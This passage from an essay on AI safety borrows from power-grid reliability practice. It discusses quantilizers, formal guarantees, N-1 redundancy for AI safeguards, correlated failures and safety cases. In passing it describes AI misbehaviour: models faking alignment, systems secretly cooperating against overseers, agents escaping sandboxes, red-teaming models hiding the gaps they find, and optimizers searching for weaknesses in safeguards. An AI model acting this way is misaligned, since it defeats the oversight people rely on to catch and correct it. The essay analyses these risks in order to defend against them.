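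Another approach is to make the optimizer less thorough, which researchers call mild optimization. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a version called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works in three steps:

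1. Start with a range of possible actions, each with a probability, such as the actions a person might take.
2. Rank them by how well they serve the stated goal, and keep the best fraction q.
3. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was originally. If harmful actions originally had total probability p, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most p/q.

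Suppose a quantilizer dispatches the triangle and initially gives equal probability to every output from 0 to 200 MW at bus 1. It has no information that outputs above 180 MW are insecure.

| Rule | Output at bus 1 | Average cost per hour | Chance that the dispatch is insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-1 optimum with the wrong rating | 200 MW | $9,000 | 100% |
| Quantilizer, cheapest tenth | 180 to 200 MW | $9,300 | 100% |
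| Quantilizer, cheapest half | 100 to 200 MW | $10,500 | 20% |
| Random choice from the whole range | 0 to 200 MW | $12,000 | 10% |
| N-1 optimum with a flat 10% margin | 180 MW | $9,600 | 0% |

The flat margin is cheaper than drawing from the cheapest half and is always secure. It does better because whoever set it knew that the rating might be too high by as much as 20 MW. If the lines could carry only 170 MW, the grid would always be insecure under the margin, while the quantilizer would choose an insecure dispatch 30 percent of the time. A quantilizer is therefore more useful when nobody knows how large the error is or where to look for it.

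Even a 20 percent chance of drawing an insecure dispatch may be too high. An insecure dispatch harms the grid only if a line fails while that dispatch is in force, but one bad action by an AI system might do lasting damage. If a quantilizer drew a new dispatch every five minutes, the chance of at least one insecure draw in an hour would be 93 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting range. Suppose operators had previously run bus 1 anywhere between 140 and 180 MW, perhaps because they had seen the lines sag. A quantilizer that drew from the cheapest half of those dispatches would choose an output from 160 to 180 MW. Its dispatches would cost $9,900 an hour on average and always be secure, even though nobody had discovered that the rating was wrong. But they would save only $300 an hour compared with copying the operators.

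The bound also weakens as the quantilizer becomes more selective. If one in a million of the original actions is catastrophic and the quantilizer keeps the best thousandth, each choice can have up to a one in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic.

### Objections to formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough for guaranteed-safe AI. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. An AI system that could carry out a complicated plan to take control would need a fairly predictable world, and people could then model that world too. And every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

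The reply about predictability seems the weakest. An AI system could adapt as it goes, without knowing the system's layout beforehand, while the verifier has to cover every route in advance. The reply about explicit assumptions is better. FirstEnergy's line ratings were wrong in 2003, but because they were written down, investigators could compare them with the actual trees. This made it possible to correct the practice, though only after people had lost power.

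Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that even a mathematically guaranteed system can fail to provide safety. The formal definition of safety may be too narrow, as it was for voltage in Spain. Or the system may perform so much worse than its rivals that nobody uses it.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the concern about performance by arguing that much of the work is done only once. After researchers have written good specifications and built verification tools, checking each new system should take less work, whereas a company that relies on testing has to repeat a full set of tests for every model. This depends on the same specifications remaining adequate as AI systems become more capable, which nobody has shown. Grid regulators address the concern by making every company follow the rule, so that none can gain by ignoring it.

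*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment and stating the conditions in which the system should be safe. They overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too small, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too large. Long argues that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason.

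Grid engineers have also had trouble setting the boundaries of their studies, as in the 2011 blackout in southern California. But the utilities there could have extended their studies by adding known transformers on neighbouring networks. If an AI agent can write and run new programs, engineers may not know in advance what to add.

These criticisms apply less to narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues give as examples DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and chips that someone can switch off remotely. Dispatch is closer to these tasks than to running an open-ended agent, because its outputs are a few hundred numbers whose effects engineers can mostly calculate.

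### Requiring bounds to hold after one safeguard fails

AI developers could also apply the N-1 idea to the safeguards around an AI system. This is an extrapolation from grid practice, since no AI standard or company policy described here uses the rule. A developer would take three steps:

1. List the safeguards, such as the sandbox (an isolated environment for running the AI system), the programs that monitor its actions, and the training meant to make it behave well.
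2. Assume that each safeguard fails completely, one at a time, and show that the others still keep the system within its bounds.
3. After a real failure, restrict the system until it could withstand another one, and set a deadline for doing so.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) comes close to the second step. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any single one. If one fails, the others should help prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff. In 2026, AI agents went beyond their intended bounds several times, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

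OpenAI's evaluation is still weaker than N-1 because it tests whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage of development. A set of protections can pass that test even if removing any one of them would leave the rest inadequate, just as three lines can carry a city's power when two could not. Under an N-1 rule, OpenAI would have to repeat the evaluation without the sandbox, then without the monitors, and so on.

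The rule would also be hard to meet, because it could require OpenAI to show that a model would stay within bounds without a sandbox, using monitoring and the model's own good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to act as people intend) to prevent harm. If the remaining safeguards were not enough, the developer could meet the rule by giving the model less access or less difficult work, as a grid operator reduces the output of a distant plant.

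### Safeguards that fail together

Using several safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10 percent, and nine of the ten add no protection.

Even an unlikely common cause can matter almost as much. Suppose one event has a 1 percent chance of defeating every safeguard, and each safeguard otherwise fails independently 10 percent of the time. With three safeguards, the chance of losing all of them is about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent without the common cause. With ten safeguards, the chance would still be about 1 percent.

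Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. For example, a model might pretend to be aligned during training, or several AI systems might secretly cooperate against the people overseeing them. The techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods had almost all the same weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaved well in training but learned the wrong lesson from it.

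Dung and Mai found more promise in combining debate and representation engineering, two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the combination covers almost all of the seven conditions.

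This combination would fail the N-1 standard, however, because only debate protects against a model that pretends to be aligned, and only representation engineering protects against secret cooperation. If either technique stopped working, the other would not replace it. An N-1 rule would require at least two techniques for each condition. Dung and Mai don't apply this test, and they stress that their whole analysis is theoretical and tentative.

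The grid's contingency lists treat the loss of two lines on the same towers as one event. AI developers could likewise count a joint failure of an agent and its monitor as one event if both come from the same original model. This works only for shared weaknesses that someone has noticed, and AI developers have far fewer years of failures to learn from than grid engineers do.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

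The N-1 rule allows full optimization within its limits, which is important if AI companies are to accept a similar rule. A quantilizer always gives up some performance, while a constraint reduces performance only when it rules out a better plan. In the triangle example, N-1 would add nothing to the cost if demand were only 200 MW, because the cheap plant could safely supply all of it.

Outsiders can also check whether a grid operator followed the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI. Regulators and the public could challenge a written specification, and rival companies or countries could check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. They compare this to nuclear treaties that countries accepted partly because they could verify one another's compliance. A practical difficulty, Ammann adds, is that the people who rely on a proof also need evidence that it refers to the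 system in use.

The most serious difference is that an AI optimizer might search for gaps in its safeguards, which grid equipment does not do. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would get past every safeguard. If an AI system picked one plan at random, the chance of picking such a plan would be 0.1 percent. Over 1,000 independent random picks, the chance of at least one getting past would be 63 percent. If the system could predict which plan would get past and its objective favored that plan, the chance would be close to 100 percent. Failure rates measured in ordinary use would then be a poor guide to the risk.

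A highly capable AI system might search for flaws, as electricity traders did, or break limits by mistake, as neural networks trained for dispatch did. Its developers need protection against both.

OpenAI tries to find gaps first by having teams of its strongest models attempt to escape from its systems or reach the internet. This is more like hiring traders to attack a market's rules than contingency analysis. It can reveal failures that no engineer would have listed, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a more capable model would fail too. The models doing the testing might also hide what they find.

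Engineers also understand grids much better than AI systems. No equations like those for power flow predict how a large model will behave after further training. The grid's advantage is smaller than it appears, since many blackouts began with wrong data, unknown settings or failures that nobody had modelled. But engineers could usually explain those blackouts afterwards and add what they learned to their grid models, while a lesson from one AI model may not apply to the next.

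### Safety cases before training

Among major AI companies' proposals in 2026, the closest to a grid-style requirement was OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

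According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and should track whether it recognizes that it is being tested.
- **Containment.** They should strengthen sandboxes by letting models from the training run attack them, after a safety analysis, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.
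- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

The automatic pause is a form of corrective security. It protects people only if the monitor detects the problem and stops the run in time, so it needs the same kind of check as a grid's emergency ratings, in this case of how much harm the model could do before the pause takes effect. The guidelines apply only to training by reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company.

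A safety case is more flexible than N-1, because a developer can argue from any relevant evidence and include risks that no fixed list contains. It is also harder to judge, because reviewers can disagree about how convincing an argument is, whereas investigators can settle most questions about N-1 by calculation. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would greatly improve on current practice.

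Nobody enforces these guidelines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk. But AISI wants to help the industry develop good practices that could later become formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. The electricity industry founded NERC in much the same way in 1968, and NERC's standards became mandatory 39 years later.
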